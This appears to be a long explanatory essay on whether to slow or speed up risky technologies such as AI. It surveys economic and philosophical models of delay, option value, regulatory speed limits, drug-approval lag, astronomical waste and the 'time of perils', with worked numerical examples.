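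McAleese's figure for safety research is the weakest part of his calculation. Progress might slow as researchers finish the easy problems, or speed up as more people join and researchers learn which kind of system they must make safe. He assumed that these effects roughly cancel out. He calls his estimates very uncertain, but argues that they need only be within a factor of ten because existential risks vary so much in size. That accuracy is enough for a comparison with asteroids, but not with human-made dangers that add about half a percentage point of risk a year.

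### When protective research is also dangerous

Governments can change the order in which technologies arrive only if they can tell protective ones from dangerous ones. Nielsen doubts they often can. A missile shield protects a country from attack, but it weakens the other side's ability to retaliate, so the country with the shield might be more willing to strike first. Some people see geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, as a defence against global warming. But Bostrom has warned against forms of it that would let individuals make drastic changes on their own, and the climate scientist Alan Robock worries that it could disrupt the Indian monsoon. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who makes sure only his own side receives it.

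Nielsen finds that well-informed people often call such cases obvious but disagree about the answer. Bostrom's 2002 list of protective technologies included surveillance, which Nielsen expects to increase risk by default, and superintelligence, which Nielsen thinks few people would include today. He wonders whether people's labels just reflect whichever danger they are worried about at the time. In 2002, the public worried a lot about nanotechnology and little about AI.

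The problem is worse when the same research produces both the protection and the danger. AI researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a system on people's judgements of its behaviour, partly to make AI safer. The method also made chatbots much more useful, which helped attract investment. Nielsen and many others have argued that some safety work has probably sped up AI.

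AI companies often say they have to build more capable systems to learn how to make them safe. Nielsen accepts this if the aim is to make a particular system behave as its makers intend. He thinks building more capable systems is also likely to be destabilising, because it leads to other capable systems that nobody has made safe. A few years after a huge team has built a leading system, a small team can often build a better one, and the small team may have different aims.

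The table above suggests that it is better to judge a research project by how much it speeds up the defence and the threat than by whether it is labelled "defensive". Suppose a project brings the defence forward by three years and the threat by one. It narrows the gap by two years, so it is useful even though it is partly dangerous, but everyone else preparing for the threat has a year less to do so. If it brings both forward by two years, the gap stays the same and everyone has two years less to prepare. Nobody can estimate these dates precisely, but people who disagree about whether a technology is "defensive" might still agree on whether it would speed up the defence or the threat more.

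Who does the research matters too. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that a development helping attack and defence equally is neutral for security, unless responsible countries make it and gain an advantage over potential enemies. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, lists proposals for managing AI that automates AI research. Several are plainly protective, such as making society more resilient and speeding up work on ways to verify what other developers are doing. Another is to extend the American lead so that the United States has more time to manage the risks. Chinese officials would probably see that proposal as a threat, and might speed up China's own AI research in response.

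Nielsen finds existing technologies easier to classify, and gives flame-retardant building materials and safer aircraft as clear examples of protection. The flame-retardant example is less clear than he suggests, because regulators have banned several of the chemicals as toxic. He recommends repeated assessments by independent people and more historical study of which inventions had surprising effects.

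He also explains why a delay may provide little protection unless somebody pays to develop defences. When the Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, crashed several times, passengers could see the danger, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Customers demand much less protection when the harm falls on strangers, comes decades later or is hard to measure. Most catastrophic risks have at least one of these features, so if a government slows a dangerous technology but leaves the defence to the market, the defence may still not exist when the delay ends.

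Nielsen's last complaint is political. He argues that differential technological development assumes the solution to technology's problems is more technology, which gives more power to the people who build it. He also thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly in 2002, because a ban can be worth having even if it won't stop a determined developer.

### The value of keeping a choice open

People can also use extra time to find out whether a technology is dangerous at all. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of postponing a decision until better information arrives. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the argument in 1974 in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, using the example of developing a wild area. A developer who leaves land alone this year can still build on it next year, but she can't restore a wilderness once she has destroyed it.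 Arrow and Fisher showed that this difference is a reason to develop less now, even for someone who cares only about the average outcome.

Suppose a new technology has an 80 percent chance of being good and a 20 percent chance of being bad. If it is good, it is worth 10 in total, including 1 in the first year. If it is bad, launching it does 30 worth of irreversible harm. Launching now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average, so it looks worthwhile.

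Suppose that after a year of waiting, everyone will know whether the technology is good or bad. They will launch it only if it is good, and will lose one year's benefit, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. If they learn nothing during the year and launch anyway, waiting is worth only 1.2, which is less than launching now. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only because of what they learn. Even a weak check can justify a year's wait if it never rejects a good technology and catches more than about 13 percent of bad ones.

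Irreversibility matters just as much. If people could withdraw a bad technology after a year, with only a tenth of the harm done, launching now would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3 = 7.4, slightly more than waiting.

The prospect of better information does not always favour caution. *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility* (Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich, 2000) models people who consume something whose possible harm accumulates, such as fuel, when scientists will later learn how harmful it is. These people can expect to manage the problem better once they know more, so they may feel able to consume more today.

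Gollier and his co-authors found that which effect is stronger depends on people's risk aversion (how much they dislike a gamble) and their prudence (how much they save because of one). In the basic model, the prospect of information makes people cut back early only if their prudence is more than twice their risk aversion. With one standard formula for preferences, this requires a coefficient of relative risk aversion below 1, and economists often use higher values. The case for caution is stronger when people cannot reduce the stock later. Someone who argues for delay because "we will know more in ten years" therefore also needs to explain why people couldn't act on that knowledge if they went ahead now.

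David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, laws and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission on motor cars in the early twentieth century, which thought the worst problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. The commission had the opportunity to plan for cars but could not foresee what they would do to cities.

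Collingridge's dilemma limits what an early delay can achieve. If the commission had held back cars for ten years, its members might have spent the time studying dust. Collingridge advised preferring technologies that people can correct cheaply and quickly, and avoiding dependence on one before its effects are known. This advice is least helpful when the first use could cause a catastrophe, because any correction would then come too late.

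### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Whether a pause produces knowledge depends on where the knowledge comes from. *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024), studies a technology whose dangers people discover over time, regardless of how much they use it. The technology is more productive than the one it replaces, but it may prove open to disastrous misuse, and some industries would then be unable to switch back. The paper finds that society should adopt it gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster.

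They also found that if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly, because there is more to lose. Firms that don't bear all the damage adopt it too quickly. Applying the same rule to every industry helps, but usually doesn't fully fix the problem.

Waiting can provide evidence about whether a technology is dangerous. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a technology is dangerous and that, if it is, warning signs appear at an average rate of 0.3 a year. The chance that a dangerous technology shows no sign for five years is e^(−0.3 × 5), or about 22 percent. After five years without a sign, the chance that the technology is dangerous therefore falls to about 5 percent. This holds only if warning signs could have appeared during those years. If they appear only after millions of people use the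 technology, five years of not using it leave the chance at 20 percent.

Joshua Gans made this objection in a 2025 paper, *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*. He found that when regulators can learn about harms only from real use, there is generally a case for adopting AI faster, so that the harms show up sooner and people can respond. The case is stronger if adoption is reversible.

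The example with a harm of −30 shows what is right about Gans's argument and where it fails. Suppose nobody learns anything by waiting, but a year-long trial at a tenth of full scale would reveal whether the technology is good.

| Plan | Average value |
|---|---|
| Launch fully now | 2.0 |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | 1.2 |
| Run a small trial that does a tenth of the harm if the technology is bad | 6.7 |
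| Run a small trial that does all of the harm if the technology is bad | 1.3 |

When harm is proportional to scale, as with most medicines, a small trial is much better than either waiting or a full launch. But learning by doing is no use when even the smallest trial could cause the full catastrophe, as physicists feared the first nuclear explosion might, because people would discover the danger only by causing the catastrophe.

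Some harms can be discovered only after many people have used a technology and years have passed. From the 1940s, American doctors gave pregnant women the synthetic hormone DES to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 researchers linked DES to a rare vaginal cancer in some of the women's daughters, who were mostly in their teens or early twenties. The cancer affected roughly one exposed daughter in a thousand. A small trial would probably have missed it even after twenty years of follow-up, and a two-year trial would have missed it even with a million women.

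### Technology speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model. In each period a firm chooses a level for its technology, which can mean how capable it is or how widely people use it. The firm can raise the level or hold it steady, but never lower it. A higher level brings more benefit if the technology is good for society and more harm if it is bad, and nobody knows at the start which it is. People learn more as the level rises and as time passes, and the two sources can interact. For example, a side effect might become visible only after years at a high level.

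A regulator wants what is best for society. The firm knows at least as much as she does and is more willing to take risks, either because it captures an unusually large share of the gains or because it doesn't suffer all the harm. The regulator doesn't know what private information the firm has or exactly how willing it is to take risks. She can tax or subsidise the firm based on its whole history, or forbid certain levels.

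An adaptive speed limit is a cap on the level in each period. The firm can choose any level up to the cap without penalty, but the penalty for exceeding it is infinite. The cap never falls, and the regulator decides how quickly to raise it based on what she has learned. She sets it by working out how fast she would go if she controlled the technology herself and had only her own information. She stops raising the cap after bad news and raises it sooner after good news.

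Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that this policy has the best worst case. Society does at least as well on average as if the regulator had controlled the technology herself, whatever the firm privately knows and however much it likes risk. No other policy can guarantee more, because the firm might have no extra information.

The proof relies on what the regulator can infer when the firm goes slower than the limit. Suppose that full deployment is worth 10 to society if the technology is good and −20 if it is bad. The firm would gain 10 or lose 5. Deployment is then better for society than holding back if the chance of a bad technology is below one in three, and better for the firm if that chance is below two in three. If the firm holds back, it must think the chance is above two in three, so holding back is better for society too. The regulator therefore only has to prevent the firm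 from going too fast. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that this remains true over many periods, when the firm may also hold back to wait for more information.

A tax on each increase in the level would not give the same guarantee, because it might discourage the firm from expanding a technology that is probably good. The speed limit lets the firm expand up to the cap without penalty.

The second theorem is about whether the regulator will keep to her policy. A policy is time-consistent if she never reaches a point at which another policy would do at least as well in every case and better in some. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, with a finite number of technology levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy that guarantees the best worst case for every kind of firm in the model. If she also paid the firm to move closer to the cap, the worst case might be the same, but she would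 later want to cancel the payment because it could tempt the firm to continue after privately receiving bad news.

This is a useful result because politicians often abandon promises about technology, and a rule that nobody later wants to change is more believable. But it depends on assumptions that don't always hold:

- The firm is at least as willing to take risks as society. A vaccine manufacturer that fears lawsuits and earns only a small part of the vaccine's benefit may be too cautious, and a cap can't make it go faster.
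- There is one firm, and the regulator can observe its level and enforce the cap. If there are rivals in other countries, the cap might just change who goes first.
- Harm increases smoothly with the level. If the harm begins suddenly at some unknown level, the smaller steps below it may teach very little about it.
- The regulator knows how much good or harm each level would do in either case, and how likely each case is. The theorems say how to turn her judgement into a rule, but they can't correct a bad judgement.

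The guarantee is also about the worst case, so a regulator with good reason to trust a particular firm's information might do better on average with a different policy. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also show how to include protection in the model, by letting a bad technology become good, for instance because researchers discover how to make it safe. If a technology has a 20 percent chance of being bad and researchers have a 5 percent chance of fixing it each year, the chance that it is still bad after ten years is about 12 percent. They assume that a fix is no easier, and may be harder, once the technology is at a higher level. If expansion cut the researchers' yearly chance to 2 percent, the chance that the technology is still bad after ten years would be about 16 percent. An adaptive speed limit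 is still the best policy in their sense, although the regulator has to set it differently.

In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo judged that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments seemed premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. How much people learned is strong evidence that they learn about AI by doing. The lack of significant harm is weaker evidence that the letter was premature. Even if continuing had carried a 10 percent chance of disaster, which would have made it a risky decision, it would have turned out well nine times out of ten.

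### Whether early delay buys much

If people learn about safety mainly from the finished technology, slowing its development years in advance may achieve little. One reason, according to McAleese, is that many safety experiments require a real AI system, and results from the wrong kind of system may not apply to the one that matters. The closer researchers are to the first superintelligence, the more confident they can be that they are studying the right kind. Bostrom relies on a similar claim in his 2026 paper when he places the pause just before full deployment.

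Suppose that safety research lowers the risk by one percentage point a year before the real system exists and by five points a year afterwards. Ten years of early delay would then lower the risk as much as two years of late delay. But a late pause is hard to sustain, because the finished system is valuable and rivals may be close behind. If the pause could last only six months, it would lower the risk by 2.5 points, while an early delay of three years would lower it by three. So even if the objection is right, the choice between early and late delay depends on how long a late pause could realistically last.

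An argument in *Superintelligence* goes further and makes the danger a reason to start early. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a step-by-step reconstruction of the book's reasoning, begins with the premise that society will prepare seriously only when it takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously, which will happen only once a large research effort is under way. On this argument, an effort that starts earlier will take longer because it begins with less advanced tools, so society will have more time for serious preparation.

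An effort that starts today might take 30 years, while one that starts 20 years from now might take 15. Starting today brings the technology five years sooner but doubles the time for serious preparation. This argument for starting early is valid, but it assumes that people will start to prepare once the effort begins, and they might race instead. It also gives little support for speeding up an effort that is already large, because the public has already been warned and greater speed only shortens the time left to prepare.

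Some preparation can begin before the technology is finished. Before the first nuclear test, physicists could probably have measured some of the reactions that worried them. The scientists who designed a COVID-19 vaccine within days relied on years of earlier work on other viruses. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some measures are possible only if people begin before AI progress accelerates sharply, such as agreements to share power after AI reaches human level and reforms to slow-moving institutions. A country that expects to lose a contest for power would have to negotiate a sharing agreement while the outcome is still uncertain, because it would have little to offer after losing.

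An early delay is most useful for work that takes many years and doesn't depend on the details of the final system, such as negotiating treaties, training inspectors or building vaccine factories. It is much less useful to people who need to test the system itself, and it doesn't help those who won't start work until the system exists.

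## What delay costs

Even a delay that people use well can cause deaths and prolong other dangers. Some philosophers also count the good years that may be lost if a better future starts later.

### Deaths while a treatment waits

The COVID-19 vaccines provide an unusually good measurement of the harm from delay. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated how many deaths the vaccines prevented in 185 countries and territories in the year after 8 December 2020, when the first person outside a trial received a dose. They fitted a model of the epidemic to each country's deaths, then ran it again without vaccines. Using officially reported deaths, they estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths. Because many countries record deaths poorly, the researchers also used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected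 in a normal year. This raised the estimate to 19.8 million, or 63 percent of the deaths the model predicted without vaccines.

Preventing 19.8 million deaths in a year means preventing an average of 1.65 million a month, or 1.2 million using the lower estimate. A one-month delay could have caused more deaths than the monthly average, because few people had received a vaccine in early 2021 and most of the deaths prevented came later. If infections had continued at a steady rate, starting everything a month later would have caused as many extra deaths in that year as the vaccines prevented in its final month, when they protected far more people. But the average may also be too high, because Watson and colleagues assumed that people and governments would have behaved the same way without vaccines, when many would probably have taken more precautions.

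An extra month of testing would have had to reveal a terrible fault to justify the deaths caused by the delay. About 4.4 billion people received at least one dose of the vaccine in the first year. If there was a 1 percent chance of a hidden fault that another month would have exposed, the fault would have had to kill about one in 27 of those people for the delay to prevent more deaths, on average, than it caused. Doctors would have noticed a fault that deadly long before billions of people had the vaccine.

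The answer changes if nobody can stop the harm once it starts. Suppose a different technology could kill all 8 billion people, and each month of delay also led to 1.65 million deaths. Waiting a month would then save lives on average if it lowered the chance of disaster by just over 0.02 percentage points. This calculation counts only people alive today.

Slow delivery also leads to deaths, even after a vaccine has passed its trials. Watson and colleagues estimated that Covid-19 vaccines would have prevented more than twice as many deaths in low-income countries if each country had met the World Health Organization's target of vaccinating 40 percent of its people by the end of 2021.

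### Drugs that arrive late

Economists have argued about delays in approving new drugs since the 1970s. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, the United States began to require proof that new drugs were effective, in addition to proof that they were safe. Sam Peltzman, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), concluded that the law had more than halved the flow of new drugs and that patients had lost more than they gained. Around the same time, the pharmacologist William Wardell described a "drug lag", in which Americans received new medicines years after British patients did.

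But the lag that kept good drugs from Americans also spared them practolol, a heart medicine available in Britain that damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens. Its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

A fair estimate has to count both the benefits of faster access and the harm from unsafe drugs. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and three co-authors tried to do this for the 1992 law that set deadlines for drug reviews. They estimated that faster access was worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs that later proved unsafe caused the loss of about 56,000, even on very pessimistic assumptions. They inferred the benefits from drug sales, so their figure is too high if doctors overrated the new drugs. Still, the harm would outweigh the benefits only if the benefits were less than half the lower estimate.

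The right amount of caution also varies between diseases. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated the standard of evidence that would do patients the least harm overall. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, they found that regulators should accept roughly ten times the usual chance of approving a useless drug. They found the usual standard too lax for some milder conditions.

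People notice the victims of a faulty drug much more readily than the victims of a late one. Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 lives a year, but has a 5 percent chance of a hidden fault that would kill 5,000 people before the drug was withdrawn. Another year of study would find the fault. On average, waiting that year would lead to 950 deaths and prevent 250, so the regulator should approve the drug now. Yet an official who approves it has a 5 percent chance of having to answer for 5,000 deaths, which medical records could link to the drug and which could lead to lawsuits.

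If the official waits, the people who die are recorded as dying of their disease. Nobody can tell which of them the drug would have saved, and most of their families have never heard of the drug. AIDS patients in the 1980s were an exception, because they followed the research closely and knew they might not live to see a drug approved. In October 1988 activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters, and over the next few years the agency created faster routes to approval.

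Fear of blame is a good reason to suspect that officials are too cautious about ordinary drugs, but this reasoning doesn't apply to a technology that could kill everyone. No one would be left to blame the official who approved it, so fear of blame is a weaker restraint. Its developers also stand to profit from an early launch.

The benefits of such a technology are also much less certain than those of the vaccines Watson and colleagues studied, which had already worked in trials. Bostrom cites 170,000 deaths a day as a harm of waiting for superintelligence, but these are people it might save, if it works as hoped and somebody can turn its discoveries into treatments in time.

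### A future that begins later

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom measured delay by the people who would have lived if humanity had spread into space sooner. Stars burn up their fuel whether or not anyone uses the energy. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has 10¹³ stars, and that computers built around each star could carry out 10⁴² operations per second. If simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations per second, the number of people who could live there at once is:

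10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

If each life lasts about a century, every century of delay prevents 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second. For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, Bostrom also gave an estimate that assumes 10¹⁰ biological humans around each star. Delay would still prevent more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

These numbers seem to make an overwhelming case for speed, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Let p be the chance that humanity ever settles the stars, r the value of each year once it has, and T the number of years until the stars burn out. If settlement starts after a delay of d years, the expected value is:

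p × r × (T − d)

A delay of d years loses p × r × d. If the delay also raises the chance of success by Δ, it gains about Δ × r × T. The delay is therefore worthwhile if d is less than about (Δ/p) × T. This threshold doesn't depend on r, because extinction would prevent as many lives in every remaining second as delay prevents in each second it lasts. A larger number of lives per second is therefore not a reason to hurry.

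If T is a billion years and p is close to 1, one percentage point of extra safety is worth a delay of about 10 million years, the figure Bostrom gave. A one-year delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by one in a billion.

This is an argument for safety, which sometimes requires speed. Bostrom's rule would favor hurrying if waiting added more to the state risk than it removed from the step risk.

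The argument also requires that distant years count for nearly as much as the present one. If each year counts for 1 percent less than the year before, the entire future is worth only about 100 present years, and an extra percentage point of safety justifies a delay of about one year rather than 10 million. Bostrom says his conclusion holds under some discounting, but it would not hold at the rates economists ordinarily use. Later writers often leave out the question of delay. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical Waste*, they typically use that phrase to mean the loss if humanity never expands at all.

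The person-affecting view leads to a different answer. If nobody alive today will live to see the stars settled, extinction would take an average of about 40 years from each of the 6 billion people alive when Bostrom wrote. He considered this a disaster similar in scale to world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not override everything else.

But Bostrom thought it overconfident to give less than about a 1 percent chance that some people alive today will survive that long, since researchers might learn to stop ageing. Those people might gain billions of years of life. How much that is worth to them depends on whether extra resources keep improving a life. Bostrom observed that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off than many people of modest means, but thought that longer life and greater mental powers might not lose their value in the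 same way.

If they don't, extinction is far worse for living people than losing 40 years each, but so is any delay longer than their remaining lives. For someone with 40 years left, a delay of 50 years is as bad as one of 10 million. A person who holds this view therefore has to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

### Whether progress brings the end closer

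Bostrom's calculation assumes that each year of delay removes a year from the beginning of humanity's future without adding one at the end. The philosopher Toby Ord questions that assumption in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). He imagines a burst of progress that advances everything by a year, including science, the economy and moral standards. Whether this is good depends on whether it also makes humanity end sooner.

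Suppose humanity has five years left, and the quality of life in those years is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, a total of 15. If progress jumps ahead by a year, people skip the year worth 1. If the end comes on a fixed date, they still get five years, now worth 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the total rises to 20. If the end comes when they reach a certain point in their development, they get only the years worth 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the total falls to 14.

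Faster progress would not change the date of an asteroid strike or the death of the sun, but it could bring nuclear war, exhausted resources or a lethal invention sooner. Ord compares speeding up progress in the latter case to skipping an early track on an album that steadily improves. You reach the best songs sooner, but you hear one fewer good song.

Ord doesn't claim to know which ending is more likely, but he objects that economists and historians who praise progress seldom ask. They have shown that progress has made life better on average, but their evidence can't rule out that it has also shortened humanity's future. Many economic models assume that the future never ends, which hides the problem. This reminds Ord of a Ponzi scheme, because each generation's gain comes from the next and the debt never falls due. Economists who discount the future can still favour faster progress when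 it shortens that future, but only because they care less about the people at the end.

Speed can be worthwhile even if the two endings aren't equally likely. An extra year of progress always removes one year at today's quality of life, and it adds a year at the final quality only if the date of the end is fixed. So it is worthwhile, on average, if the chance of a fixed date is greater than today's quality of life divided by the final quality. In the example, a chance above one in six is enough. For someone who expects life to become a hundred times better, a chance above 1 percent is enough. But humanity reaches a fixed end only if it first survives everything it invents, so anyone who uses this argument still needs a view about human-made risks.

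The argument also doesn't show that progress should stop. Ord accepts that progress may be better than stagnation even if it eventually leads to disaster. He is also open to speeding up only some kinds of progress, but points out that if faster progress is bad overall and some parts of it are good, the remaining parts must be worse than the average. He suspects that the worse parts may include some science and technology, and that moral and institutional progress may be the parts to speed up.

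### The time of perils

Some writers think humanity is passing through a uniquely dangerous period, after which it will be either safe or extinct. Carl Sagan called this the "time of perils", and Derek Parfit and Ord have made similar claims. If they are right, delay keeps humanity in the dangerous period for longer.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) model this idea in *Existential Risk and Growth*. In the simplest version, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. To get the total risk, they multiply the hazard rate at each stage of technology by the time spent there, then add up the results. Doubling the pace halves the time spent at every stage and so halves the total risk.

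Suppose there are three stages, each lasting 20 years at the normal pace. The hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year in the first, 0.5 percent in the second and 0.1 percent in the third, after which humanity is safe.

| Pace | Chance of catastrophe in the first 20 years | Chance of catastrophe ever |
|---|---|---|
| Half speed | 2.0% | 24.4% |
| Normal | 2.0% | 13.1% |
| Double speed | 5.8% | 6.8% |
| Normal, then stop for good at the second stage | 2.0% | 100% |

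At double speed, people reach the dangerous second stage after ten years instead of twenty, so the first two decades are riskier even though the total risk is lower. People who live through the acceleration could easily believe it was a mistake. Stopping for good is the worst choice in the long run, because any constant hazard eventually leads to catastrophe.

If the hazard rate never falls far enough, catastrophe is certain whatever the pace. A brief acceleration would not change the total risk, although it may bring the disaster sooner. So the model supports acceleration only if humanity is already on course for safety. The philosopher David Thorstad has complained that people mostly assert that humanity is on such a course without much argument.

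Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to expect it. As people grow richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they give up more consumption for safety. Let A be the level of technology, which sets how much people could consume, and x the fraction they actually consume. They sacrifice the rest for safety. The hazard rate is:

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

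Here δ̄ is a constant, and α and β measure how strongly technology and consumption affect the hazard rate. In the main example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people keep consuming the same fraction x, the hazard rate doubles. If they instead keep their consumption at its old level, x halves and the hazard rate falls by half. Growth therefore allows people to lower the hazard rate without consuming less than before.

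Whether they use those means depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is above 1, a planner who weighs consumption against survival will eventually give up enough consumption for humanity to have a chance of surviving in the long run. Risk rises and then falls, like pollution in some countries as they grow richer. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve. If γ is 1 or less, catastrophe is certain in the long run. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, in line with common estimates.

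In their example, today's hazard rate is about 0.1 percent a year and starts to fall in about 25 years. The chance of surviving from now on is about 65 percent. A sudden jump of ten years' progress raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, because the dangerous period is so long. The hazard rate eventually falls by only about 0.4 percent a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. Even here, where the model favours speed, cutting the hazard rate by a tenth at every stage would raise the chance of survival by about 2.9 points, about four times as much as the decade of progress.

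### What has to speed up together

The conclusion depends mainly on the assumption that protection speeds up along with danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which it doesn't. Safety measures improve with time, however fast technology grows, and cut the danger from any given technology in proportion to 1/(1 + t)² after t years. Technology grows as (1 + t)^k. Raising k from 0.5 to 1.5 lowers the chance of survival from about 13.5 percent to zero, because technology then outpaces the safety measures.

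Progress on treaties and the training of inspectors may well depend on time rather than technology, since negotiators don't work faster when laboratories do. Tests for new diseases are more likely to improve with technology. The model also assumes that a sensible but impatient planner chooses the level of safety. Rival governments may not choose sensibly, however rich they become. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner add in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) that people might hand control to an AI with fixed values before they recognise the danger, and so never spend the money on safety.

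The simple model also leaves out step risk, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk. Suppose a dangerous advance takes ten years, with a hazard rate of 1 percent a year while the work goes on. If researchers do it in five years and the hazard rate doubles, the total risk of catastrophe stays at about 10 percent. If the hazard rate quadruples, the total risk rises to about 18 percent. Evidence from protein structures and the tile game suggests that people who hurry make more mistakes per project, which points towards a higher total risk. Nobody knows how strong the effect would be in a dangerous field.

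Good policy can offset some of this, because a planner who sees faster and riskier research will pay for more protection. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates the benefit when each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. The formula is better suited to shared precautions, such as testing sewage for new diseases, which protect against the risks of many experiments at once.

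In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the pace of technological growth with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". According to a passage from the paper reprinted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this pace can be finite if faster experimentation raises the hazard more than proportionally, but it is always above zero while any state risk remains.

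The safest pace may be above zero but still slower than today's. Suppose that at the present pace total state risk is 10 points and total step risk is 2, and that doubling the pace halves state risk and doubles step risk. The safest pace is about 2.2 times the present one. If state risk is 2 points and step risk is 10, the safest pace is a little under half the present one. The model rules out stopping for ever, which few people propose, but whether to go faster or slower than now depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

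The result is about speeding up every technology together, so it gives even less guidance about a single technology. It does not support the suggestion at the end of Faster, please!'s *AI acceleration*, a newsletter article about the paper, that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that holding back tools for engineering pathogens while supporting vaccines may well lower the risk from pandemics more than changing the pace of all research. They also say that their argument is not a case against regulating risky technologies, since strict regulation is one of the main ways growth makes their imagined world safer.

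### A year without science

Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, asked whether the world would be better off if science paused for a year. He told 80,000 Hours in *Matt Clancy on whether science is good* that he at first thought the value of scientific progress was obvious, but then decided it was a mistake to take it for granted. The question matters in practice because if better peer review sped up science by 10 percent, the world would be about a year ahead after a decade.

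Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, estimated the benefits of a year of science from past improvements in income and health. For the costs, he assumed that new biological abilities will at some point begin a time of perils, in which people can misuse them to cause more frequent and deadlier pandemics. Pausing science for a year would lose a year of progress but also delay those dangers by a year. The delay has some value in itself, because the world may change in the meantime so that the dangers never arrive.

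Clancy based the size of the danger on a forecasting tournament in which subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) debated the risks. He estimated that the experts' forecasts implied about 20 times as many extra deaths a year as the superforecasters' did, and an annual risk of extinction about 140 times as high.

If civilisation is certain to survive, the pause is a bad idea on either set of forecasts. In *Report on the desirability of science given new biotech*, Clancy explains that the new dangers would have to raise yearly mortality by roughly 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points to cancel the benefits of science, and both groups of forecasters expected a far smaller increase.

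The possibility of extinction makes the answer much less clear. With the experts' forecasts, one version of the model implies that slower science is better for anyone who values the long-term future at more than about 400 years of present-day welfare. With the superforecasters' forecasts, the threshold would be far higher, at tens of thousands of years by simple proportion. Clancy himself favours faster science. But anyone who accepts Bostrom's billion years of settled galaxies would value the future at well above either threshold, so Clancy's model would imply that they should support a pause whichever group's forecasts they trusted.

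Clancy's main model and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's both include a time of perils, but delay has opposite effects in them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that enough progress ends the danger, so faster progress shortens it. In Clancy's model, progress starts the danger but doesn't end it sooner. He also tried versions in which better science reduces the danger, and the benefits of science still outweighed the deaths short of extinction. For extinction, much depends on whether the research that makes attacks possible will also produce a defence, and how soon.

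### Whether economic growth makes AI more dangerous

The same question was disputed for AI in 2013. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued that slower growth would probably improve the chance of friendly AI (FAI), meaning advanced AI whose goals are good for people. He thought that making AI friendly depends on insights that each build on the one before, while many people working separately could assemble an unfriendly AI from pieces. He also thought that an unfriendly AI would benefit more from computing power. A richer world could pay for more researchers and computers, so he expected growth to speed up the dangerous work more than the safety work.

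Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, replied in *Economic growth and parallelization of work* that even if Yudkowsky was right about the two kinds of research, economic growth should have the opposite effect. Unless the population grows too, it mostly means that each person gets more done. A researcher with better tools can complete in one career what would otherwise take several people, who would each have to learn the subject. That should help most with the kind of research that is hard to divide.

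Suppose building an advanced AI takes 3,000 researcher-years and 100 people are working on it, so it will be ready in 30 years. Making it safe takes 25 years of work that can't be split among researchers, so the safety work is finished first. If growth doubles the number of researchers, the AI is ready in 15 years, but the safety work still takes 25. If growth instead doubles each researcher's output, the AI takes 15 years and the safety work 12.5, so the safety work is still finished first. Yudkowsky is right in the first case and Grace in the second, although even in the second the margin for error shrinks from five years to two and a half.

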